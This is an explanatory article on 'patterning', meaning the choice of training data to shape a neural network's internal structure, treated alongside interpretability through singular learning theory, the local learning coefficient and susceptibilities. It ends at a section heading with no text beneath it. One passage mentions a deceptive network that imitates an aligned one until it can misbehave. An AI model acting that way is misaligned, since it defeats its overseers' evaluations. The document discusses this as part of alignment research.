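# Designing training data and reading trained weights as two halves of AI alignment

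## The two tasks: reading a trained network and choosing the data that forms it

Patterning is the problem of finding training data that will give a neural network a chosen internal structure or make it generalise in a chosen way. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) presented it as the counterpart of interpretability, the study of what has formed inside a network after training. Both authors work with singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Researchers in this field hold that AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to try to do what people want, needs both tasks. There have been few experiments so far. Wang and Murfet worked with small networks in January 2026, and in September *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet,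 2026) applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human judges.

A neural network consists of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. Training starts with roughly random weights. For each example, the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The examples come from a training distribution, the probability distribution that determines how often each kind of example occurs. A mixture of nine parts prose to one part code is a different training distribution from an even mixture, even if both draw on the same files. Developers choose the architecture, the training algorithm and the data, but the training process determines the weights.

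Two networks can score equally well on the same data and still behave differently on new cases. Suppose a company trains a filter to catch fraudulent email, and in its archive every fraudulent message came from outside the company and every honest one from a colleague. One network might learn signs of fraud, such as an urgent tone or changed bank details. Another might check only the sender's address. Both would score perfectly on the archive and on any test drawn from it, but the second would block email from a real customer and let through fraud sent from a colleague's stolen account. A better test would reveal the difference, but only if someone had already thought to include such cases.

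Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training distribution does not single out one solution. One example is a task that Wang and Murfet adopted from earlier work, in which small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learn to judge whether a string of brackets is well formed. The training strings fit two different rules. Li and colleagues had found that some separately trained copies learned one rule and some learned the other, and that the mix depended on factors such as the architecture and the random starting weights.

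### From data to behaviour

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences in generalisation come from differences in internal structure, meaning the algorithms, representations and circuits that determine how a network computes its outputs. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one identifiable operation. A well-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "Murfet" followed "Daniel" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Murfet" after the next "Daniel". Components in one layer record which word preceded each word, and components in a later layer use that record to find the word that followed the earlier "Daniel" and copy it.

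The training distribution shapes a network's internal structure, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Interpretability researchers start with the finished weights and try to work out what structure they contain, and from that what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. In alignment training, developers change the data, check the resulting behaviour, and hope that the network has formed the internal structure they intended.

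In a September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland, executive director of the research organisation Timaeus, described a separate difficulty for each task (Hoogland, 2025). The first is that two networks can behave identically on the training distribution and still diverge once they are in use. His example is a deceptive network that imitates an aligned one until it has an opportunity to misbehave, and he looks to interpretability to tell the two apart. The second is that training can reach the same loss by different routes and so produce different structures. His remedy is to choose the right data, and he is willing to define alignment as that choice. Asked why data should matter more than the other ingredients, he said that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data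 often arrive at very similar representations.

Hoogland argues that current alignment methods, though they look quite different, are all ordinary training methods applied to different data. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next word of internet text, and instruction tuning teaches it to predict the next word of good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, a network produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This builds reasoning ability when an automatic checker marks solutions to maths and coding problems. When the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, the same method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In constitutional AI, a model revises its own training material to follow written principles and then trains on the result. Developers use similar loops on maths problems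 to raise capability.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the same point by saying that these methods modify the "effective data distribution". The word "effective" is needed because not all of these methods use a fixed dataset. Instruction tuning uses a file that exists before training starts and could be edited. In reinforcement learning, the network generates the answers it then learns from, so the training distribution changes as the network does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat this as a further problem that any account of how data shapes structure has to solve. The description of alignment as data shaping fits reinforcement learning least well.

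### How the pairing took shape

Much of the thinking about data predates this group's use of the word "patterning". In a May 2024 podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Daniel Filan asked Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, what the theory could do about the risks of advanced AI. Murfet described RLHF and safety fine-tuning as "engineering the data distribution" and said that structure in the data seems to determine the network's structure quite strongly. He therefore worried that training might deeply inscribe patterns that explain a great many things, such as arithmetic (an example borrowed from the alignment researcher Nate Soares), but inscribe the preferences developers add through RLHF less deeply. If conditions then change between training and use, the shallower structures could break, leaving a network that is still capable but no longer aligned.

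Murfet mostly proposed reading trained networks. He wanted to find out how patterns in data become circuits, and then to measure which circuits would survive a change in the data. He called this a motivating story that did not yet have much support, and said it was hard to know exactly how it would help with alignment. He gave no method for calculating what data would produce a desired circuit.

In October 2024 Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, filled in the stretch between data and structure. They named four kinds of structure and proposed to study the correspondence between them:

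- patterns in the data, such as repeated phrases or nested brackets
- the geometry of the loss landscape, which is the surface one gets by plotting the loss against every possible setting of the weights
- the learning process, with its stages and the order in which abilities appear
- the computation in the finished network, including its circuits

Later papers call this the "S4 correspondence", after the four structures. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, data shapes the landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training determines which algorithms the network learns.

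Wang and colleagues found evidence for parts of this in a two-layer language model. They computed a measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, separately for each attention head, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on. The curves of this measure over training fell into groups that matched the heads' functions. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. The team also disabled each head in turn and found that this one mattered more for predicting punctuation and syntax, which supported the suggestion. They had some confidence in the order of the measure's values but could not guarantee the values themselves, and a two-layer model is much simpler than a commercial one. Still, the comparison links a particular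 part of a network to a particular kind of data, and anyone hoping to choose data that forms a particular part would need such links.

Wang and colleagues aimed to understand internal structure and did not try the opposite direction. They wrote of "correspondence or duality", citing well-known cases in mathematics and physics where one object becomes clearer through its relation to another. In Filan's November 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland discussed tracking the loss landscape around a network through training, and how the landscape around a finished network changes when the evaluation data changes. Work on the latter was only starting. He hoped it would give warning that a network had switched to another way of computing on unfamiliar inputs, but he also did not propose using it to choose training data.

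The 2024 statements already include the claims that alignment training works through data and that data determines structure, along with the wish to understand that link. They don't present designing training data as a task in its own right alongside interpretability.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described both tasks in a position paper published in February 2025. They argue that networks that perform equally well in training can contain different algorithms, so evaluations alone cannot establish that a system is safe. Current alignment methods influence those algorithms only indirectly, through data. Even data that specifies the intended behaviour perfectly may not be enough, because learning can favour a simpler solution that fits slightly less well. The effects of present methods also seem shallow, since other researchers have found that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning.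 They conclude that aligning powerful systems by shaping their data requires understanding how data shapes structure and how structure determines generalisation. They therefore call for progress in both interpretability, which they label "learning to read", and patterning, which they label "learning to write". Patterning was meant to turn post-training, the stage at which developers make a pretrained model into an assistant, into a science of "pattern engineering", and so to move gradually from indirect to direct programming of behaviour. The term "patterning" appeared here about a year before another paper used it as a title.

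Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also addressed two objections. The first is that trial and error has served machine learning well and may serve alignment too. They replied that inventors improved the steam engine by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and engineers came to need thermodynamics. Hoogland tells the same story in his talk, but his details weaken the analogy. He starts with a boiler explosion at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people, and says the parliamentary committee that followed recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. None of these required thermodynamics, which came decades later. The second objection is that the understanding they want may be out of reach. They pointed to recent successes in interpretability, but conceded that the degree of understanding safety requires could well prove intractable.

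Timaeus (2025) used the same division in a review of its work, under the headings "Reading" for interpretability and "Writing" for alignment. Under "Reading", it mentioned "susceptibilities", a tool then in development for measuring how a network responds to small changes in its training data. It placed better alignment methods, such as new techniques for curating data during RLHF, in the longer term, two years or more away. During 2025, members of the group also began to describe the writing task as partly inverting the chain from data to algorithm, by starting from a constraint on what the network learns and working back to a change in its data.

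In January 2026, Wang and Murfet adapted that tool for reading trained networks into one for choosing training data. Their method depends on the posterior, the probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data. Weight settings that predict the data well get high probability, and the distribution concentrates as examples accumulate. Training is a different process and produces a single setting. Wang and Murfet assume that it tends to find settings with high posterior probability, which they describe as a hypothesis with some support and not a theorem. Near a trained network, the shape of the posterior gives information about the network's structure. Some weights can change without affecting the output, while others can change only if weights elsewhere compensate.

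They study that shape with observables, which are numbers computed from the weights. For example, one observable records how much the loss rises when the weights of a single attention head vary and all the others stay fixed. Its average over the posterior shows how much the head's weights can vary without raising the loss much. A small change in the training data changes the posterior, and therefore the average, and the pattern of these responses helps show what the head does. Patterning uses the same measured responses but starts with the desired change in the averages and solves for the change in the data. Wang and Murfet call this the dual of interpretability and describe it as inverting the framework, although inverting a relation between data and weights is not the same as undoing an interpretation.

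They added a procedure to the earlier statements. It is narrower than their definition of the problem because it starts from desired values of observables rather than a desired form of generalisation. They leave for further study how those observables relate to properties such as safety.

Most of this work had been done at Timaeus. By June 2026, researchers from Timaeus had joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders, soon renamed it Resolution. In its founding announcement, the nonprofit said that singular learning theory might supply "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not the settings, meaning what behaviour to aim for.

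## How data selects among solutions that fit it equally well

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data equally well, so a designer can shape a network through its data only if the data also influences which of those settings training reaches. Singular learning theory has a formula for this influence, but Watanabe proved it for Bayesian learning, and developers train large networks differently. Much of the uncertainty about patterning comes from that difference.

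### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights alters the predictions at a measurable rate. Any other model is singular. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, is singular. Only the product matters, so a = 2 and b = 3 compute the same function as a = 1 and b = 6, and a curve of settings fits the data equally well. Large networks have a lot of this freedom. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a unit whose output the next layer doesn't use, so the weights feeding that unit can take any value without changing the predictions. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which is misleading when many of them make no difference.

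The local learning coefficient, or LLC, replaces the count with a volume. Start from a trained setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let the loss rise by a small tolerance ε. Write V(ε) for the volume of nearby settings that stay within the tolerance. Halving the tolerance shrinks this volume, and the LLC, written λ, records by how much:

λ = −log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], in the limit as ε goes to 0

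Halving the tolerance ε leaves half the volume of the permitted region when the LLC is 1, and about a thousandth when it is 10. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves. The paper illustrates this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For w₁² + w₂², the permitted region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region stretches out along both axes and its area shrinks only as the fourth root of ε, so the LLC is 1/4. A regular model with d weights has an LLC of d/2, while a singular one can have a much lower value.

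The lower a solution's LLC, the more directions its weights can vary in without raising the loss much. Throughout the theory, "simple" means having a low LLC. Levine leaves open whether simple solutions are also easier for people to interpret.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates exact values for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Representing the sixth input constrains three weights that were free in the pentagon solution, and each adds one half to the LLC.

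### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before any data arrives. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting assigns to the data. The loss L here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct output, averaged over the examples, so a setting with loss L assigns n examples a probability of exp(−nL). The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the sum of prior times exp(−nL) over all the settings in it.

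Around a local minimum, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to that sum. The remaining settings fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, by the definition of the LLC. The region's total is then about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Minus the logarithm of this total is the region's free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Watanabe proved this expansion of the free energy under certain technical conditions, with remaining terms that grow no faster than ln ln n. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. The error term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to ln n.

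For two competing solutions, one simple and one accurate, subtracting the free energies gives the logarithm of the odds between them:

ln (odds for the simple one) ≈ n (L_accurate − L_simple) + (λ_accurate − λ_simple) ln n

If both solutions have the same loss, the first term is zero and the solution with the lower LLC gets more probability. This is called internal model selection because the solutions being compared are regions within a single model. The advantage of the lower-LLC solution grows with more data. If the LLCs differ by 20, the log-odds in its favor are about 170 at 5,000 examples and 216 at 50,000.

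Now suppose the simple solution fits slightly worse, with a loss 0.01 higher per example, while its LLC is still 20 lower. The log-odds in its favour are then −0.01n + 20 ln n, which is positive up to about 19,800 examples.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Gain from its lower LLC | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −20 | +152 | +132 |
| 5,000 | −50 | +170 | +120 |
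| 19,800 | −198 | +198 | about 0 |
| 50,000 | −500 | +216 | −284 |

The preference changes abruptly, from odds of about 80 to 1 for the simple solution at 19,300 examples to about 100 to 1 against it at 20,300. This calculation ignores the leftover terms, and a difference of 5 between them would move the crossover by about 550 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of their toy network and found that it jumps between polygon solutions as the number of examples grows, in line with the formula.

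### What this means for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this calculation to warn that even perfectly specified data may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour. In their example, a developer trains a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, which raise its LLC, while a shortcut that handles most cases correctly can have a much lower one. Until the number of examples passes the crossover, most of the posterior probability lies on the shortcut. Enough data of the same kind would produce the intended behaviour.

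More data of the same kind does not help when the shortcut fits perfectly. If the fraud filter's address rule has a lower LLC than the rule based on signs of fraud, more email from the same archive only strengthens the preference for the address rule. Honest messages from customers would change this. If they make up 1% of the data, and the address rule's loss on each is one unit higher than the other rule's, the average loss gap is 0.01 per example, as in the table. Doubling their share to 2% lowers the crossover from about 19,800 messages to about 9,100, provided the LLC gap stays at 20.

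This remedy requires examples on which the unwanted solution makes mistakes, and the designer may not have any. Wang and Murfet instead change the training distribution to alter the LLC of each solution. The LLC depends on how fast the loss rises around a solution, and the loss is an average over the training distribution. A designer can therefore look for examples that the unwanted solution gets right but would get wrong after small changes to its weights. Increasing those examples' share of the training distribution shrinks the region of acceptable weights around that solution. If the wanted solution is less sensitive to the same examples, posterior probability moves towards it. Wang and Murfet tried this on the bracket-matching task.

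The definition of the LLC limits this argument. Suppose a solution predicts every example as well as possible, and the designer doubles the weight of some examples and halves the weight of others. The extra loss at each nearby parameter setting then changes by a factor between one half and two, and a bounded factor cannot alter the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. The LLC therefore stays the same, and only adding new kinds of example or completely removing old ones could change it. But reweighting does change the volume at any given tolerance. If the extra loss around a solution doubles everywhere, the acceptable volume falls by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is the LLC. For an LLC of 100, this lowers the log-odds by about 69. Reweighting can therefore still move the posterior a long way, and estimates of the LLC can reflect the change because researchers make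 them at a finite tolerance.

The theory does not imply that the simpler solution is worse. Levine notes only that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one. Sometimes the simpler solution is the one that generalises, as in the main experiment on whether ordinary training follows the same trade-off.

### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step, or with a variant such as Adam. Larsson (2026) remarks in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* that there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions. The argument that they do rests mostly on empirical results.

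Wang and Murfet cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), who trained between ten thousand and a million copies of several networks. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then recorded how each copy labelled 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labellings are possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 per cent of the outcomes. The same few dominated the estimated Bayesian posterior. For the most common labellings, the probability of training producing a labelling was typically within a factor of ten of its estimated posterior probability. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as the batch size. The posterior estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The experiment also doesn't show whether networks that agree on 100 ordinary test images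 would agree on unusual inputs, where differences in internal structure matter most.

Direct sampling has given a less favourable result. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until they found networks with no errors on training sets of at most 32 examples. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the small training sets were the reason and compared sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using small networks whose weights could take only two values. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. That fits the idea that the two methods converge, although anyone using patterning would want to apply it to far more than 600 images.

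These studies compare final outcomes. Chen and colleagues also followed the course of training, and in their toy network each drop in the loss under SGD came with a jump in the estimated LLC. They proposed that a jump in the posterior underlies every such transition. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off in transformers with 2.65 million weights.

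Carroll and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. In each sequence, a hidden rule with eight coefficients linked the inputs to the outputs with some noise, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The rules came from a fixed list, whose length varied from 1 to 32,768 across networks, and one further network received a new rule for every sequence. A network can memorise the list and work out which rules match the pairs so far, or it can estimate the coefficients afresh by ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules that are not on the list. For any finite list, memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution. As the list grows, that advantage shrinks and there is more to memorise. The free-energy formula therefore suggests that networks with lists of intermediate length should learn ridge regression first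 and switch to memorising later.

That is what happened. With lists of 16 to 128 rules, the networks first came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new rules fell and then rose. The error began to rise after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 rules, and after about 14,700 with 128. With shorter lists, the networks went more or less directly to memorising. With 362 rules or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Changing the training distribution alone therefore changed which algorithm the finished network used. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with the length of the list, and overtook that of the ridge networks at around the lengths where networks first came close to ridge regression before memorising.

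Some results fit the formula less well. It implies that memorising should eventually win for a list of any finite length, but the networks with long lists never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but reach no firm conclusion. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks also stopped rising for lists longer than 32 rules, perhaps because the networks had memorised them incompletely. For the longest lists there was no memorising network to measure, so the comparison could not cover the cases where the prediction failed. The comparison also substitutes training steps for the number of examples in the formula, an analogy that no theorem supports.

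Larsson has since described a mechanism that could explain part of the agreement. He modelled SGD as downhill motion plus random noise of equal strength in every direction, and studied how the weights drift among settings that already have zero loss. His calculation suggests that, with a very small learning rate, the weights drift towards regions with a lower LLC and that the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. He did not prove that the process converges to this limit. The noise in real SGD also differs by direction, and the result does not cover networks with non-analytic activation functions, such as the widely used ReLU.

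Training settings also affect which solution a model reaches. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated LLC fell and its test accuracy rose, with the data unchanged. A calculation based only on the data and the posterior does not account for these effects.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem when they read a trained network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows the practice of taking the weights that training reached and treating the neighbourhood around them as a small Bayesian model, however the network got there. Designing training data requires the stronger assumption that a new training run on altered data will move towards the solutions that the posterior favours. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026),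 which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, describes the theory's link to stagewise learning under SGD as conjectural, and Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions by the same geometry.

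## Measuring how a network responds to its data

A designer who wants to shape a network through its data needs to know how the network responds to each kind of example. The direct method is to make one kind more common, retrain and compare, but that takes a full training run for every kind. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these runs with a calculation borrowed from physics. A magnet's susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak applied field. For a neural network, a small shift in the training distribution replaces the field, and the posterior average of an observable replaces the magnetisation.

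### Definition and derivation

Let q be the training distribution and q′ some other distribution, such as computer code. A mixture with a small share h of the new data is

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

For weights w, the loss on this mixture is L(w) + h ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The posterior probability of w is proportional to the prior times exp(−nβ[L(w) + h ΔL(w)]). The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the posterior concentrates. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and smaller values flatten it.

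Write φ for the observable and ⟨φ⟩ for its posterior average. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h rises from zero, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The derivative reduces to a covariance in four steps:

1. Raising h from 0 to a small value δ multiplies the unnormalised probability of each setting by exp(−nβδ ΔL(w)), which is approximately 1 − nβδ ΔL(w).
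2. If the old probabilities add up to 1, the probability-weighted sum of φ changes from ⟨φ⟩ to ⟨φ⟩ − nβδ⟨φ ΔL⟩.
3. The total probability changes from 1 to 1 − nβδ⟨ΔL⟩.
4. Dividing the sum by the total, and ignoring terms in δ², gives a new average of ⟨φ⟩ − nβδ(⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Adding new data lowers the probability of weight settings that do badly on it. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. The covariance depends only on the posterior for the existing data, so calculating it doesn't require training on the shifted distribution.

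Suppose four equally likely draws from the posterior have observable values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and loss differences of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The observable averages 0.5, the loss difference averages 0, and their product averages −0.5. The covariance is therefore −0.5 and the susceptibility is 0.5. The new data gives more weight to the two draws where the observable is 1, which raises the observable's average.

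The formula is accurate only for small shifts. With nβ = 30 and a new-data share of 1%, it predicts that the average rises by 30 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. Exact reweighting of the four draws gives 0.646. With a share of 10%, the formula predicts an average of 2, which is impossible because the observable never exceeds 1. The exact answer is 0.998.

### From single examples to any shift

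The new data can also be a single example z. Writing ℓ_z for the loss on that example, its susceptibility is

χ_z = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

The loss on any distribution q′ is an average of losses on single examples, and covariances average in the same way, so the susceptibility for q′ is the average of χ_z over the examples in q′. Over the original training distribution this average is zero, because adding more of the same mixture changes nothing. If half of the added examples have a susceptibility of 2 and the other half have −1, the average is 0.5. A designer who has measured a set of examples once can predict the response to any mixture of them without sampling again. The prediction leaves out interactions, such as when two kinds of example have an effect only together.

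Baker and colleagues checked this on a small language model, where an example is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. They estimated each attention head's susceptibility to whole datasets in two ways, directly and by averaging over tokens. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.958. New data made up only 10% of the mixture in the direct experiments, so the averages should have been ten times as large as the direct estimates, and the fitted ratio was 9.8. In the study of reward models, Wang and colleagues use the same covariance formula for preference data.

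What a susceptibility measures depends on the choice of observable. Baker and colleagues use the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. The posterior average of this rise is proportional to the head's estimated local learning coefficient, so the susceptibility approximates how fast the head's estimated complexity changes with the data. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) lists other observables. One is the loss on a second example, which gives a measure of how training on one example affects the prediction of another.

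### Estimating the response matrix

Elliott and Murfet explain the response matrix with a simulated magnet, a grid of 20 by 20 spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall divides the right half into an upper and a lower room, both open to the left half. They recorded the spins' random fluctuations and computed the covariance of each of six spins with the total spin of each region. Each spin covaried most with its own region, with values from 25 to 41. Spins in the two rooms had covariances of only 0 to 1 with the room across the wall. A spin in the upper part of the left half had a covariance of 15 with the upper room and 3 with the lower one. A reader could work out the layout from these covariances alone.

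In a related experiment, whether the wall was visible in the covariances between spins depended on the temperature. At one temperature, a spin's covariance with its own side of the wall was more than 25 times its covariance with the other side. Near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align, the ratio fell to about 1, although the wall was still there.

The procedure for a neural network has five steps:

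1. Choose the observables. For language models, these have mostly been the losses of individual attention heads.
2. Sample settings of the weights near the trained network. The sampler starts from the trained weights. At each step it estimates the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, moves slightly downhill, pulls the weights back towards their starting point and adds random noise. Researchers call this method stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. To study one head, they let only that head's weights move, so each head needs its own run.
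3. At regular intervals, record the observable and the loss on every example under study.
4. Calculate the covariances across the recorded draws, reverse the sign, and average over several independent runs, known as chains.
5. Put the results in the response matrix, with one row for each observable and one column for each example.

Wang and Murfet multiply the finished matrix by a small change in the data to get the expected change in the observables, up to the factor nβ.

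The sampler approximates a local posterior proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where w* is the trained weights and γ is the strength of the pull towards them. The theory does not determine nβ, γ or the step size. Researchers have chosen quite different values, both for language models (*Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) and for networks trained on simulated physics (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*).

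| Study | Network | nβ | γ | Step size | Chains | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Language model, 3 million weights | 30 | 300 | 0.001 | 4 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Language model, 14 million | 3 | 300 | 0.00001 | 4 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Language model, 1.4 billion | 10 | 300 | 0.00001 | 4 | 100 |
| Physical-data study | Grid model, 15 million | 50 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 12 | 512 |
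| Physical-data study | Particle model, 0.4 million | 1,385 | 1 | 0.000001 | 16 | 200 |

In the ordinary posterior, nβ equals the number of training examples. The values here are far lower, so the samplers explore a much flatter distribution.

Poor settings can make the estimates meaningless. If the steps are too large, the loss may jump or never settle. If they are too small, successive draws are nearly identical and the covariance is estimated from very little information. If the pull is too weak, the weights can drift to a different solution. In the physical-data study, Hitchcock and colleagues plotted the loss at each sampling step. They looked for a rise followed by steady fluctuation, and rejected settings that produced spikes, strong correlation between successive steps, or chains that levelled off at different values. None of these checks uses the susceptibilities, which makes it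 harder to tune the sampler towards a preferred answer. But they did not test systematically how the results change among settings that pass, and Baker and colleagues describe the effect of these settings as poorly understood.

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that estimates based on a finite dataset approach the true susceptibilities as the dataset grows. Even with a large dataset, a sampler that explores the posterior badly can still give wrong values. When a designer inverts the matrix of susceptibilities, errors matter most where the network responds only weakly.

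The method is also expensive because it needs separate runs. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 measuring all 384 attention heads of a model with 410 million weights at one point in training, and about $5,000 on a model with 1.4 billion weights.

### Pairing patterns in data with groups of components

A response matrix for 16 heads and 20,000 tokens has 320,000 entries. Singular value decomposition breaks it into a sum of simpler tables. Each entry in a simple table is the product of a score for its head, a score for its token and the table's overall strength. The first table accounts for as much of the matrix as any single table of this kind can, and each later table accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The tokens with large scores in a table suggest a pattern in the data, and the heads with large scores respond to that pattern together.

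For example, suppose heads A and B have a susceptibility of −2 for repeated phrases and 2 for word endings, while heads C and D have the opposite values. One simple table reproduces all eight values. It scores A and B as 1, C and D as −1, repeated phrases as −1 and word endings as 1, and it has a strength of 2. Reversing the sign of every score would give the same table, so only the contrast between positive and negative scores has meaning. The decomposition also gives the pseudo-inverse, which a designer uses to work back from a desired response to a change in the data.

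A negative susceptibility for a head and a token means that changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. Baker and colleagues call this expression and take it as a sign that the head helps predict the token. They interpret a positive value as suppression, meaning that the head hinders that prediction.

### The induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. The model had learned to predict text from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, scientific papers, legal opinions and emails. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of the Pile's subsets, standardised the values for each head, and decomposed the matrix separately for each layer.

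The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads scored similarly on it, and it contrasted word endings with spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's ability to divide text into words.

The second component contrasted repeated phrases with word endings. A pair of tokens counted as a repeated phrase if it had appeared earlier in the text and the second token followed the first less than 5% of the time in general. The component separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues such phrases, from the other heads. In this model, the circuit includes two first-layer heads that look at the previous token, one that looks at the current token, and two second-layer induction heads. The circuit's heads tended to express repeated phrases, while the remaining heads suppressed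 them. The same separation appeared in four copies of the model trained from different random starts.

The 2024 study of attention heads had already identified these heads by other methods, so this tested whether susceptibilities could recover a known answer. They did, even though the second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The result shows which heads respond together and to what kind of text, but not how they pass information to each other, which earlier researchers had worked out by examining the computation directly. The third component seemed to involve closing brackets, but its match with the heads known to handle brackets was less clear.

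Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation, the common practice of switching off a component and recording the change in the loss. The two measures were almost uncorrelated for individual tokens, and Baker and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. The lack of correlation also means that ablation cannot confirm the token-level susceptibilities, so the case for them rests on the larger patterns they form.

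### How structure develops during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measured the same small transformer at several points in its training. It treated each token's 16 susceptibilities as a position in a 16-dimensional space, then used UMAP to draw these positions on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Repeated phrases were still mixed in with other tokens after 9,000 training steps, but had separated by 17,500. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variation among repeated phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This timing agrees with earlier measurements of when the induction circuit forms.

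The maps also revealed a new group, made up of spaces that follow a run of other spaces, as in indented code. This group stuck out from the rest, and the spaces with the longest runs before them lay furthest out. Wang and colleagues call it the "spacing fin" and suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they don't explain how. The group may also arise partly because the model's vocabulary treats many spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can distort distances, so Wang and colleagues relied on large-scale features that they could also find in the original measurements.

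The maps looked very similar for all four copies of the model, although the copies used different heads for the same job. In the original, the induction heads were the seventh and eighth in the second layer, while one of the other copies used the first. A designer's request to change a head by its number would therefore mean something different in each copy.

### Clusters in larger models

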